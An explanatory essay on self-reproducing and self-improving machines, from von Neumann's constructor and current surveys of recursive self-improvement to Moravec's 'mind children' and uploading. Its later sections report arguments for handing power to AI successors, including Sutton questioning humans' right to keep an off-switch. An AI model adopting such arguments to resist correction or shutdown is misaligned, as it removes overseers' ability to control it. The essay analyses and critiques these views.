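# Machines that reproduce and improve themselves: whether they can be built and whether they should be

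## What it means for a machine to copy, build or improve itself

A self-replicating machine is a machine or program that produces a working copy of itself. A self-improving machine changes itself to perform better or produces a successor that does. Engineers and philosophers have proposed both since the 1940s. Some of the proposals are for tools, such as a small factory that multiplies itself before starting useful work. Others are for machines that would carry on civilisation after human beings or instead of them. Some critics think such machines are impossible, while others think they are possible but would forbid them.

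The idea of machines that reproduce and improve themselves is older than the computer. In an 1863 newspaper letter, "Darwin among the Machines", the English writer Samuel Butler argued that machines were evolving and that people were creating their own successors. The mathematician John von Neumann developed the first theory of self-reproducing machines and lectured on it in 1948 and 1949, but he died in 1957 with the work unfinished. The philosopher Arthur Burks completed the manuscript and published it with the 1949 lectures as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", his term for a rapid rise in machine ability. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines "mind children" because he regarded them as humanity's offspring and heirs.

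### Four abilities that people confuse

When a laptop's owner duplicates a program file, the copy works, but the original file supplies only its contents. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out that the operating system carries out the "Copy" command, so the file does not reproduce itself in any strict sense.

Building a machine takes matter as well as information. A lathe can cut many of the metal parts for another lathe, but people still supply the steel and the drawings and bolt the parts together.

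A phone keyboard improves itself as it learns its owner's vocabulary. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the grander example of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero became a much better player, but the learning framework, which people had designed, did not change.

Improving one's ability to improve is a further step. A student who switches from rereading notes to self-testing will learn every later subject faster. The machine equivalent is a program that rewrites the routine it uses to rewrite itself. The process is called recursive self-improvement when each gain also increases the ability to make the next one.

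Evidence that a machine can copy, build or improve itself is often poor evidence that it can do either of the other two. For example, an AI model that copies its files to a second server has only copied itself, because the server and the power station that supplies it already existed.

### A plan that need not contain itself

Von Neumann started from two convictions that both seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over the course of evolution, more complicated ones. The second is that machine tools are more complicated than the things they make. An automaton (his word for any self-acting machine) that builds another must contain a complete description of it, plus rules for doing the work, so it ought to be the more complicated of the two. By that reasoning, each generation of machine-built machines should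 be simpler than the last.

Self-reproduction makes the problem worse. Suppose a machine builds its copy from a full plan of itself. Because the plan is part of the machine, a full plan must include a plan of the plan, which must include a further plan, and so on without end.

One way out would be a machine that needs no plan because it copies an object by inspecting it. Von Neumann considered this but chose to start with a description instead. A machine that inspects the object would still have to describe it before building the copy, and describing it is the harder step. The parts of a real machine connect in every direction, so it is hard to keep track of which ones the description already includes.

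Von Neumann deliberately imagined a crude setting. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes a lake with an unlimited supply of parts floating on the surface: switches, girders, muscle-like parts that move things, parts that weld, parts that cut, and sensors that recognise other parts. A machine floats among them and picks up what it needs. Its plan is a chain of girders, in which a girder sticking out at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint stands for 0. φ(X) denotes the chain that describes a machine X. Von Neumann then needed three devices.

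- The constructor A takes any chain φ(X), uses it up as it reads, and builds X from the drifting parts.
- The copier B takes any chain φ(X), uses it up, and produces two chains identical to it. It does not interpret them.
- The controller C starts A and B in the right order, ties the products together and cuts them loose.

A can build any machine of the given kind from a stored description, so later writers call A, or the whole assembly, a universal constructor. When X is the assembly A+B+C itself, one full cycle of reproduction runs as follows.

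1. The machine A+B+C floats on the lake with one chain attached, φ(A+B+C).
2. C starts B, which turns the one chain into two.
3. C starts A, which consumes one of the chains and, following its instructions, builds a second A+B+C.
4. C ties the remaining chain to the new machine and cuts the two of them loose together.

The lake now holds a new A+B+C with its own description, ready to begin at the first step. Burks points out in an editor's note that the parent in this version ends up with no description, so it cannot reproduce again. If B makes three copies instead of two, the parent and offspring each keep one, and the population can keep doubling.

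The regress never starts, because φ(A+B+C) describes only the constructor (A), the copier (B) and the controller (C), and not the description itself. B supplies the offspring's description by copying the chain that holds it link by link, whether or not it is meaningful. The same chain is therefore used both as instructions and as data. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (Rocha, 2025) calls these roles active and passive. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early designs, compares the machine to a Lego kit whose instruction manual is also made of Lego, and which can read, carry out and copy the manual.

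Von Neumann argued that this scheme is not circular, even though C directs the construction of something that includes C. He had specified A, B and C to work for any X before choosing a particular X, so none of the specifications depends on the choice. He also stressed that no single component can reproduce. A constructor that works from its own description will build another constructor, but it does not copy the description, so the offspring can do nothing until someone supplies a new one.

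Programmers know the same device as the quine, a program whose output is its own source code. A quine stores a template as text, and its instructions print the template with that same text inserted into a gap. Zhang and colleagues match the pieces of a quine to A, B and C, and they trace both constructions to a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene: for every total computable function f that turns program texts into program texts, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f(x) is a program that prints x, then e prints its own text. Machines that reproduce themselves are therefore logically possible, but it is still an open question whether anyone can make one out of real materials, and how much it would cost.

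### The threshold of complexity and the inheritance of changes

Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how much a machine can do rather than how intricate it looks, and he admitted that he could not measure it. He still concluded that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can only build machines simpler than itself. Above that minimum, machines can build others that are at least as complex as themselves, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts for machines made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but said he had no good estimate.

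The cycle above shows that offspring can equal their parents. To make offspring that exceed their parents, von Neumann added a fourth device, D, which can be anything. If A+B+C carries the chain φ(A+B+C+D), its offspring will have a D that the parent lacked, and will pass it on. Somebody had to write D into the chain, though, and von Neumann held that a description is as complex as the thing it describes, so this alone does not create complexity from nothing. Growth that nobody designed has to come from accidental changes, whose effects depend on where they occur.

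Damage to the working parts of A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing fully. A random change in the part of the chain that describes A, B or C produces a defective, sterile offspring. But if the change is in the part that describes D, the offspring has a slightly different device, D′, and so does every later generation, because B copies the altered chain. A builds the offspring's machinery from the chain, so only changes to the chain are inherited, not wear on the parent's own D.

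Cells work in much this way. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) compare the constructor to ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, the copier to the enzymes that duplicate DNA, and the description to DNA itself, though they note that the match is incomplete. Von Neumann devised his scheme several years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

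The threshold is less well supported than the architecture. Crystals repeat their own pattern with very simple ingredients, and von Neumann excluded them only by requiring that a self-reproducer also be able to pass on mutations. Freitas and Merkle quote the researcher Barry McMullin, who calls universal construction "absurdly overkill" if replication is the only goal. Rocha treats the threshold as a condition for open-ended evolution, not for copying, which seems the better reading. On that reading, a simple replicator does not refute von Neumann, but the threshold is left without a measured value, so the figure of millions is unreliable.

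Another problem is telling a machine that reproduces itself from a pattern that its surroundings copy. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, offers a test. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state by a fixed rule. Under the rule "a cell becomes 1 if a neighbour is 1", ones spread across the grid, but the rule does the copying. A true self-reproducer contains a code and a machine that meet several conditions: changes to the code appear in the offspring, changes to the machine do not, the code suffices to reconstruct the machine, and removing the machine stops the code from being copied. Doubrovinski proves that this definition excludes the spreading ones, and shows, in an abstract model, that watching a run is never enough to tell the two cases apart; one has to interfere and see what happens. The claim that von Neumann's own machine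 meets the definition still depends on explicit hypotheses.

Von Neumann's fully worked design also uses such a grid. Burks explains that von Neumann moved from the lake to the grid because the floating parts were too remote from real mechanics to teach anything about mechanics, and they complicated the logic. Each square cell has 29 possible states, and one machine with its tape takes up about 200,000 cells. *From Idea to Reality* dates the first computer implementation, which made some simplifications, to 1995. The design has no fuel supply or means of repair, and it takes the elementary parts for granted. Von Neumann told his audience that by starting from ready-made parts he had thrown out half of the problem, "and it may be the more important half".

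### Self-improvement, by what improves and who drives it

Von Neumann's machines change by accident, while self-improving machines select their changes. Zhang and colleagues model self-improvement with a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, scores the outcome and outputs a modified version of the code. They conjecture that self-improvement also has a threshold: a system can sustain recursive self-improvement without human help only if it can obtain and use an adequate description of itself. They interpret the evidence as showing that present language models have only partial access to such a description.

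The conjecture concerns one self-contained program, but improvement can take other forms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive improvement as requiring only that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next, and the cycle can involve AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers together. A laboratory can improve a model that has no access to its own workings. The surveys of 2026 therefore sort systems by what changes and by who or what decides that the change is good.

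*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five things that can improve in an AI agent. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop towards a goal, together with its "harness": the instructions, tools, memory and control software around the model.

| What improves | Example | What carries over to later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A model criticises its draft and revises it | Nothing |
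| Model | A model trains on its own filtered solutions | New internal parameters |
| Harness | An agent rewrites its own tools or code | New software around the same model |
| Environment | A system sets harder practice tasks as the agent improves | New conditions for learning |
| Improver | A program edits the procedure that produces its edits | A new way of making changes |

The feedback that drives a change may come from people, from objective checks such as software tests, from the judgments of other AI models, or from a feedback mechanism that is itself being revised. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish three levels of human involvement: people review each change; an automatic signal selects the changes while people audit the results and control what goes into use; or there is no human review. They collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found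 that nearly all fall into the second category, and that nearly all study "bounded self-refinement", in which a fixed outside standard defines what counts as better. Open-ended recursive self-improvement would also change that standard or the improvement process itself. Their count may understate the most advanced work, since outsiders see only what the leading laboratories publish.

Other schemes are finer or coarser. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) has nine dimensions, including how often updates happen and what makes a change acceptable. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) has four levels: a fixed workflow, adaptation within one task, lasting change by a fixed updater, and lasting change in which the updater is also revised. The last two levels distinguish improving oneself from improving one's ability to improve, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called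 weak and strong recursive self-improvement in 2015.

A fixed improver can produce a succession of better and better agents, so such a succession does not show that a system has crossed that line. Liu and colleagues therefore look for controlled comparisons, in which the old and revised improvers work on the same starting system with the same budget. They report two. With a system called MetaRSI-v1, the revised improver gained 7.2 points in the second round against 4.9 for the old one, and 26.2 against 20.7 over five rounds, not counting the resources used to make the revision. Both improvers' gains shrank from round to round. With another system, AIDE², the two improvers finished level, at about 0.780 and 0.782. So there is some evidence that software can improve an improver, modestly and in particular settings.

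*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, or who selects and carries out the changes, from effectiveness, or what the changes achieve. An agent could work on itself without help and make no progress, even while a human laboratory using AI assistants advances quickly. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues think it plausible that a partial loop is already running, in which AI models help produce the training data for their successors. They expect the largest effects if AI could automate AI research completely.

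In the strong form of self-improvement, full autonomy, AI systems generate, test and install one improvement after another with little human direction, though they may still use chips, electricity and buildings that people provide. Demonstrating this would require AI systems that have repeated the process through several generations and become better at making improvements along the way.

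## The case for machine heirs: Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec expected machines to become fully autonomous within decades, and he thought people should welcome this. He built robots at Stanford University in the 1970s and later directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. He first set out the idea in a 1976 essay. His book *Mind Children* (1988) brought it to a wide public and appeared in six other languages. He revised his forecasts in a second book, *Robot* (1999).

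### From genes to machines

Moravec's *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, begins with DNA. A human body grows under the control of about a billion bits of genetic information, which evolution found by trial and error over at least three billion years. The process is slow because every experiment needs a new body. Eventually it produced nervous systems that can learn. Learning is faster because it stores information in the connections between cells, and these connections can change within a single life. Some animals could then pass on what they had learned, by example and later through language, which started cultural evolution. Foresight, printing and computers sped it up.

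At each step the information moved into a medium that changes faster than the last. Culture still depends on human bodies to carry it, but Moravec thought this would end once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next and would no longer need human DNA.

He also expected the machines to improve at an accelerating rate, for much the same reason as I. J. Good. In his 1976 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec pointed out that machines as clever as people could work as programmers and engineers on their own hardware and software. Each generation would be smarter and cheaper than the one before, and he saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level.

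The essay adds an economic argument. Machines would cost far less than people to produce and keep, and they could live in open space without the expensive pressurised habitats that people need. Space settlements with more machines per person would therefore grow faster and come to dominate the solar system. In the long run the ratio of people to machines would approach zero, so that "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes, inherits the universe".

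Easton (1999), in *The Reference Library*, a review column in the science fiction magazine *Analog*, summarizes the reasoning for calling such machines our children. Our children are creations of our bodies and robots would be creations of our minds, and because our minds are what make us most distinctively human, robots would be our children in the more important sense. Another reason, which Moravec gives in *Robot*, is that the machines will "grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values". Parents generally want their children to outdo them, so we should want these machines to outdo us.

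A machine could be entirely a product of human minds and share none of their values, and it would then be a child only in Easton's sense. Of the two grounds, only shared values give parents a reason to trust the child with the future, and that reason holds only if the values do carry over.

### How much computing a brain needs

To predict when this would happen, Moravec estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match a brain. He started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and computer vision programs already did similar work.

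The retina has about 100 million light-detecting cells but only a million output fibres. Each fibre reports on one small patch of the image, for example whether it contains an edge or something moving, about ten times a second. A vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result from a television picture. The retina therefore does the work of

1,000,000 results × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second.

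Moravec's estimate for the retina, 1 billion instructions per second, was about the speed of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. Moravec chose a compromise factor of 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second for the brain, or 10,000 times the power of a Cray 2 and a million times that of a typical desktop computer.

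He then plotted how much computing a dollar had bought since 1900 and found that the cost of computing had fallen about 1,000-fold every twenty years. At that rate, personal computers would close their million-fold gap with the brain in forty years, in the late 2020s. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match the brain in "a little over twenty years", though by his own figures closing their 10,000-fold gap would take nearly 27.

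The weakest step is the extrapolation from the retina to the brain. Scaling by neuron count alone gives 1 trillion instructions per second, while scaling by volume alone gives 100 trillion. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his own estimates rose across this range, from about 1 trillion in the 1970s, when he counted the brain's switching operations, to 10 trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s, when he switched to volume.

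If computing costs fall 1,000-fold every twenty years, a tenfold error in the estimate of the power needed shifts the date by less than seven years. Costs were falling even faster by the 1990s, so Moravec could raise his estimate tenfold and still expect a $1,000 machine of that power by about 2030.

Dividing 100 trillion instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that second. His figure is for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons. It therefore doesn't estimate the computing power needed for brain emulation, which has to reproduce a particular brain in detail. The figure also assumes that the rest of the brain computes in roughly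 the way the retina does.

Moravec thought chess provided a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose its moves with the power of a computer running 3 trillion instructions per second, about one-thirtieth of his figure for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and he took this as support for his estimate. The support is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and one-third or one-three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

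The estimate also does not cover who will pay for the hardware. In the 1976 essay, Moravec thought machines might match people within ten years. However, the computers AI researchers used stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, because their budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster machines. On that view, the stall explains much of the field's slow progress.

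### A path through generations of robots

Fast hardware would also need software, and in 1989 Moravec saw two established approaches to it. Artificial neural networks, which imitate the structure of nervous systems, seemed best at the kind of simple learning that slugs can do. Programs that imitated conscious reasoning could prove theorems and diagnose diseases, but they had no common sense. A medical program given the symptoms of a faulty car might prescribe an antibiotic. He thought either approach could succeed eventually, but he expected faster progress from robotics, which would add abilities in roughly the order that animals had evolved them.

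His reason was an observation later named Moravec's paradox. In the key passage, quoted in *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), a *New Yorker* review of *Mind Children*, Moravec argues that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement contain a billion years of experience of the world. Reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and works only because these older abilities support it. That is why engineers found it easier to make a computer play expert chess than to make a robot move the pieces.

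*After Life* sets out the path in stages.

- **About 2000: general-purpose robots.** They would have wheels on telescoping legs, cameras and a three-fingered hand, and would start in factories. Once they cost less than a small car, households would buy them, and independent programmers would sell software for cleaning bathrooms, cooking meals or weeding lawns.
- **Learning from experience.** Signals of success or trouble would make a robot more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. A few shouts of "bad!" would teach it not to vacuum an occupied room.
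- **By about 2020: a world simulator.** The robot would carry a general model of its surroundings, stocked with everyday knowledge such as what turning a tap does. A simulated fall down the stairs would teach it to keep away from real ones. If it also modelled other minds, signs of distress in them could count as trouble, and the robot would learn to be kind.
- **About 2030: human-level intellect.** The conventional AI industry would by then have "superb intellectual capabilities" for sale, and engineers would join them to the robots' practical sense.

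In *Robot*, Moravec reorganised the path into four generations. Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, a review in *Lingua Franca*, describes them as having the mental powers of lizards, mice, monkeys and finally people. The last generation would arrive by 2040, and machines would surpass people by 2050. *Mind Children*, published ten years earlier, had predicted the human-level stage about ten years sooner.

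### The forecasts against the record

| Forecast | Moravec's date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer with 10 trillion instructions per second | A little over 20 years after 1988 | Early: several existed by the early 2000s |
| Personal computer with the power of a brain | Late 2020s, later about 2030 | Roughly on time |
| General-purpose robots, first in factories and then in homes | From about 2000 | Late: most household robots do one job, such as vacuuming |
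| General world simulator for robots | By about 2020 | Partly met: engineers train robots in simulation, but robots lack a full stock of everyday knowledge |
| Human-level intellect | About 2030, later 2040 | Early in language and mathematics, incomplete elsewhere |

The hardware forecasts have been the most accurate. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded 10 trillion operations per second and cost about $6 million. Today a high-end graphics card for a home computer does around 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations per second. This comparison makes the forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, since the card costs more than $1,000 and reaches that speed only on work it can split into many parallel pieces.

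Moravec's paradox, that seeing and moving are harder to engineer than reasoning, has held up better than the plan he based on it. He concluded that engineers should start with the harder part, but progress came faster in reasoning. By late 2026 AI models can converse fluently and write software, and they have proved conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades, but nobody sells a cheap robot that can cook dinner and clean the bathroom in any home it enters.

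He was also right about some of what reasoning would need. In a 1998 exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, published as a commentary on his hardware paper, Moravec said that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" by trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that real intelligence takes trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Language models have both, but their knowledge comes largely from human-written text rather than robots' experience, and they are neural networks, the approach that had reminded him of slugs. He did predict how companies would produce them. Large computers "at the factory" would learn from huge collections of examples, and companies would then copy the results to many smaller machines, each "born" fully educated.

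Some researchers think the missing experience will matter, including Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025. According to Harvey Mudd College's notice of a December 2025 talk, Sutton argues that reliance on human data limits many current systems and that future ones must learn from their own sensing and acting. If he is right, Moravec may have been wrong about the order in which machines would develop but right about where they would end up.

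The delay in robotics matters to the case for machine heirs because Moravec's takeover is complete only when machines can maintain and reproduce themselves, which takes physical skill as well as intellect. An AI model that proves theorems still depends on people to mine copper and repair power lines.

### How the first readers took the book

The first reviews appeared between October 1988 and January 1989, and some were hostile. The *Washington Post* reviewer, whom Holt quotes, called *Mind Children* "the most lurid book ever published by Harvard University Press". Moravec later wrote that most reviews were kind but a few angry ones used words such as "horrific", "nightmare" and "immoral". The physicist Roger Penrose, who argues against the possibility of machine intelligence, was another critic.

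Leithauser's review was warmer and more searching. He called the book "thought-provoking on every page" and found the early chapters on robot vision so frank about the difficulties that the wilder predictions deserved a hearing. But he objected that Moravec introduces "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks, as names for a robot's success and trouble signals, then drops the quotation marks and writes as though robots had the feelings. Moravec thus assumes the point in dispute, that a mind is a kind of machine that other machinery can duplicate. Leithauser also regretted how little the book said about what people would lose, and wondered whether human beings who made themselves immortal would still be human.

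Reactions to Moravec's later book *Robot* depended heavily on the reader. Easton thought science fiction readers would find such ideas enchanting and others would find them terrifying, and that both sides held their beliefs with almost religious conviction. Holt admired the engineering but had "the gravest doubts" about the dates. He also asked what profit there is in a robot that can do everything a human being can, when unskilled labour already produces human beings so cheaply.

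### Why anyone should welcome heirs

Even if machines were certain to replace people, that would not make it a good thing. Moravec gave his moral reasons most directly in the 1976 essay. The first is that each of us will die anyway, and whatever survives of us will survive in our children and our culture, so we should be happy to see that culture become as capable as possible.

The second reason is safety. Sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or the death of the sun will threaten everything on Earth. The more varied and competent our descendants are, the better they will cope, so holding them back is "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide".

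Moravec also thought that little would have to be lost. A machine society could preserve the information in human minds and genes, and even recreate a human community if the occasion arose. People who wanted to take part in person could have a robot surgeon move their minds into machines.

The safety argument is a good reason to have capable machine descendants and an equally good reason to keep human beings alive beside them. The machines will preserve what people value only if the machines want to. Moravec wrote that they "probably should" do so for their own benefit, but he was guessing about their interests.

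The philosopher Derek Shiller defends replacement without relying on either point. Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, reasons roughly as follows.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
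3. When people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if they went to artificial beings.
5. Humanity should therefore arrange its own extinction and leave its resources to them.

Shiller assumes the first two premises and argues for the third. Most people agree that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for later generations. But that choice would also affect who meets whom and which children they have, so the people who suffer in the ruined world would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are worth living, we have not made them worse off. The wrong must then lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If this gives us a reason not to make the future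 worse, it gives us an equal reason to make it better, even if the better lives belong to different beings.

A second argument supports the same premise. Nearly every large policy has some bad effects in the distant future. If benefits could never outweigh those harms, almost every such policy would be forbidden.

Shiller thinks the beneficent choice is to have artificial children instead of natural ones, but would not force replacement on anyone or bar people from having natural children. Humanity could die out gradually, without anyone dying early, if each generation were smaller than the last. The final generation would have its artificial offspring for company. Shiller leaves open whether replacement is a duty, and calls it only "the good and decent thing" to do.

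Shiller thinks it will be easier to design new beings than to improve human beings, whose bodies evolution did not make easy to fix, and improved human beings would still need a great deal of food and land. As for diversity, designers could give artificial beings far more varied forms and minds than people have, and small human communities could remain for diversity's sake. Shiller admits that someone who finds the conclusion unacceptable could treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. The first assumption is the most vulnerable, because if the successors were not conscious, there would be no better lives to weigh against what would be lost.

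Other philosophers have defended more modest versions. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that creating such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after ours. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) consider silicon successors for a future in which carbon-based life can no longer live on Earth. They would give an AI system the typical dispositions of human beings, without uploading anyone's mind. Because they treat replacement as a last resort, whether machines would have better lives hardly matters to their argument.

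Sutton comes closer to Moravec's original view. In a September 2025 interview on Patel's podcast, he argued that succession is inevitable, whether by AI systems or by people enhanced by AI. His argument has four steps: nobody governs humanity as a whole or could impose a common plan, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time.

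He then gave reasons to welcome this. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. AI systems are designed, so their makers can understand and change them, and they may in turn design others. Sutton considers this shift from replication to design one of the great transitions in the history of the universe and thinks people should be proud to bring it about. He thinks we can choose whether to regard the machines as our offspring. If we do, we may think differently about controlling them. In an October 2025 article excerpted by Slashdot, he asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did something wrong.

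The four steps concern what will happen, and the first depends on a political fact that people could change. Patel accepted them but pointed out that kinship is not much comfort, since we would not happily hand power to our human descendants if we learned they would be Nazis. Sutton replied that people should not feel entitled to control the distant future, but he agreed that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with the fourth step, because if the most intelligent agents will gain power whatever anyone wants, it is unclear what difference consent could make.

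*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026), is the fullest recent defence. It argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, but does not call for human extinction. The paper says that evolution limited human virtue, but designers could make machines far more compassionate and scrupulous. Machines could also be much more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up when technology changes too quickly for human deliberation.

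The essay's more original claim is that a moral error could waste nearly all the resources of space. Suppose that under one respectable ethical theory, the best future contains as many happy lives as possible, even if each is only slightly happy, while under another, adding lives below a certain level of happiness makes the world worse. The first theory's ideal future might then be actively bad under the second. People spend little time on such questions and seldom act on the answers.

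Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future built on a compromise between reasonable theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that a future nobody steers by moral values would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. The argument depends heavily on these guesses, because the case for handing over to machines is far less pressing if humans would do nearly as well by muddling through.

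The essay also sets conditions that no present system meets. Before any handover, there should be strong evidence that the machines are not scheming. They should have stable preferences but be willing to revise their values for good reasons. They should also be better at philosophy than the best humans and have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as those involved in running a company. People might keep control of nearby space. Giving digital minds political rights could make the handover gradual, since they would eventually outnumber human voters.

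By late 2026 both these views and confusion about who held which had spread well beyond philosophy. In May 2026 Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* called people with such views "AI successionists". Torres (2026), who criticises all such programmes, objects in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label leaves out the many people who want transformed human beings, perhaps uploaded ones, to replace the present species. Moravec belongs in both groups. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, attributes to the writer Dan Faggella the stricter view that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

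It is hard to tell how many people in the field agree. After three weeks in San Francisco, the writer Ruxandra Teslo reports in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that many people there regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Teslo estimates 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. This is one person's estimate, and it may include people who expect a handover but don't want one. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has denied supporting a handover, though Williams doubts the denial. An employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that human disempowerment was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and that disempowerment was still much better than everyone dying.

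## The case for moving human minds into machines

Machine heirs would carry human culture forward but would do nothing for the people who built them. Moravec found that disappointing. In *After Life* he imagined people who had gained very long lives but spent them "staring stupidly" at machines that tried to explain their discoveries in baby talk. He wanted people to take part themselves. That would require mind transfer, or uploading, which means moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer.

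Genetic engineering looked like an easier way to keep up with machines, but the better brains and bodies fit for space that it could give later generations would still be made of protein. Protein survives only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and radiation easily damages it. Neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, while computer parts in 1989 could already switch billions of times. Moravec expected robot builders to use whatever material suited the job, including living tissue, so he called a superhuman made only of protein "just a second-rate kind of robot". Transplanting a human brain into a robot body would not help either, because the brain would be as limited as before.

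An improved human being is second-rate only when compared with machines on speed and intellect. Moravec's case is for people who want to compete on those terms, which someone content with a long and healthy life has less reason to do.

### An operation on a conscious patient

Moravec described the transfer as surgery that replaces the brain one layer at a time.

1. An anaesthetic numbs the skull, and the patient stays awake. A robot surgeon opens the skull and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. A cable runs from the hand to a computer that is powerful enough to run a mind but has no program yet.
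2. The instruments scan the top few millimetres of tissue. Magnetic resonance yields a three-dimensional chemical map, and tiny antennas pick up the pulses that pass between neurons.
3. The surgeon combines these measurements with a thorough knowledge of the brain's architecture and writes a program that models the layer. The program receives copies of the signals that reach the real tissue.
4. The surgeon compares the program's output with the tissue's and adjusts the program until the two match almost perfectly.
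5. The patient tests the program with a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes override the layer's own signals and send the program's output to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases the button several times and should notice no difference.
6. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The layer still receives signals but no longer affects anything, so the surgeon cuts it away.
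7. The hand sinks a little deeper and starts on the next layer.

When the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand and the abandoned body dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient wakes in a robot body of their choice. The patient never lost consciousness, or even a train of thought, before that moment of darkness.

The button is there to reassure the patient, but it cannot show whether the result is conscious or the same person. If the program sends the right signals, the parts of the brain that speak and press buttons will behave as before, so the patient will report no difference either way. The test also lasts only moments, while learning alters the connections between neurons over hours and years. A program that reproduced a layer's signals perfectly but could never change would pass, and the patient would wake up unable to form new memories.

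### What a transferred mind could do

The new computer has a speed control. During the operation it ran slowly to stay in step with the old brain, but the patient can now turn it up and think a thousand times faster, with enough time to research whether to catch a falling cup. At that speed, a month would feel like most of a century, so Moravec expected people to rewrite their own minds to delay boredom and hold more memories.

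A program can also be copied. Several versions of one person could live at once, and a stored copy could replace anyone who died in an accident, though without the experiences since the last backup. With enough copies in enough places, permanent death would become very unlikely. A mind could travel between planets as a laser message and enter a body at the other end. Moravec imagined a visit to a neutron star in a robot made of the star's own matter. Nuclear reactions are about a million times faster than chemical ones, so the traveller might return after a minute with a year's worth of memories.

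Copies that had lived apart could later merge their memories. Different people could do the same and pass on skills and attitudes directly. Nobody could carry all of civilisation's knowledge, so people would keep exchanging parts of their minds for better ones. In the long run, Moravec wrote, "you will remember mostly other people's experiences", and ideas of life, death and identity would lose their present meaning.

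This conclusion fits poorly with Moravec's original aim, which was to give an individual the advantages of machines "without loss of personal identity". A backup protects someone's memories and character, but it has little left to protect if the person trades these away piece by piece. He compared the result to people picking up ideas from one another and to sexual reproduction reshuffling genes. But ideas and genes already outlive people, and he had wanted the individual to survive as well.

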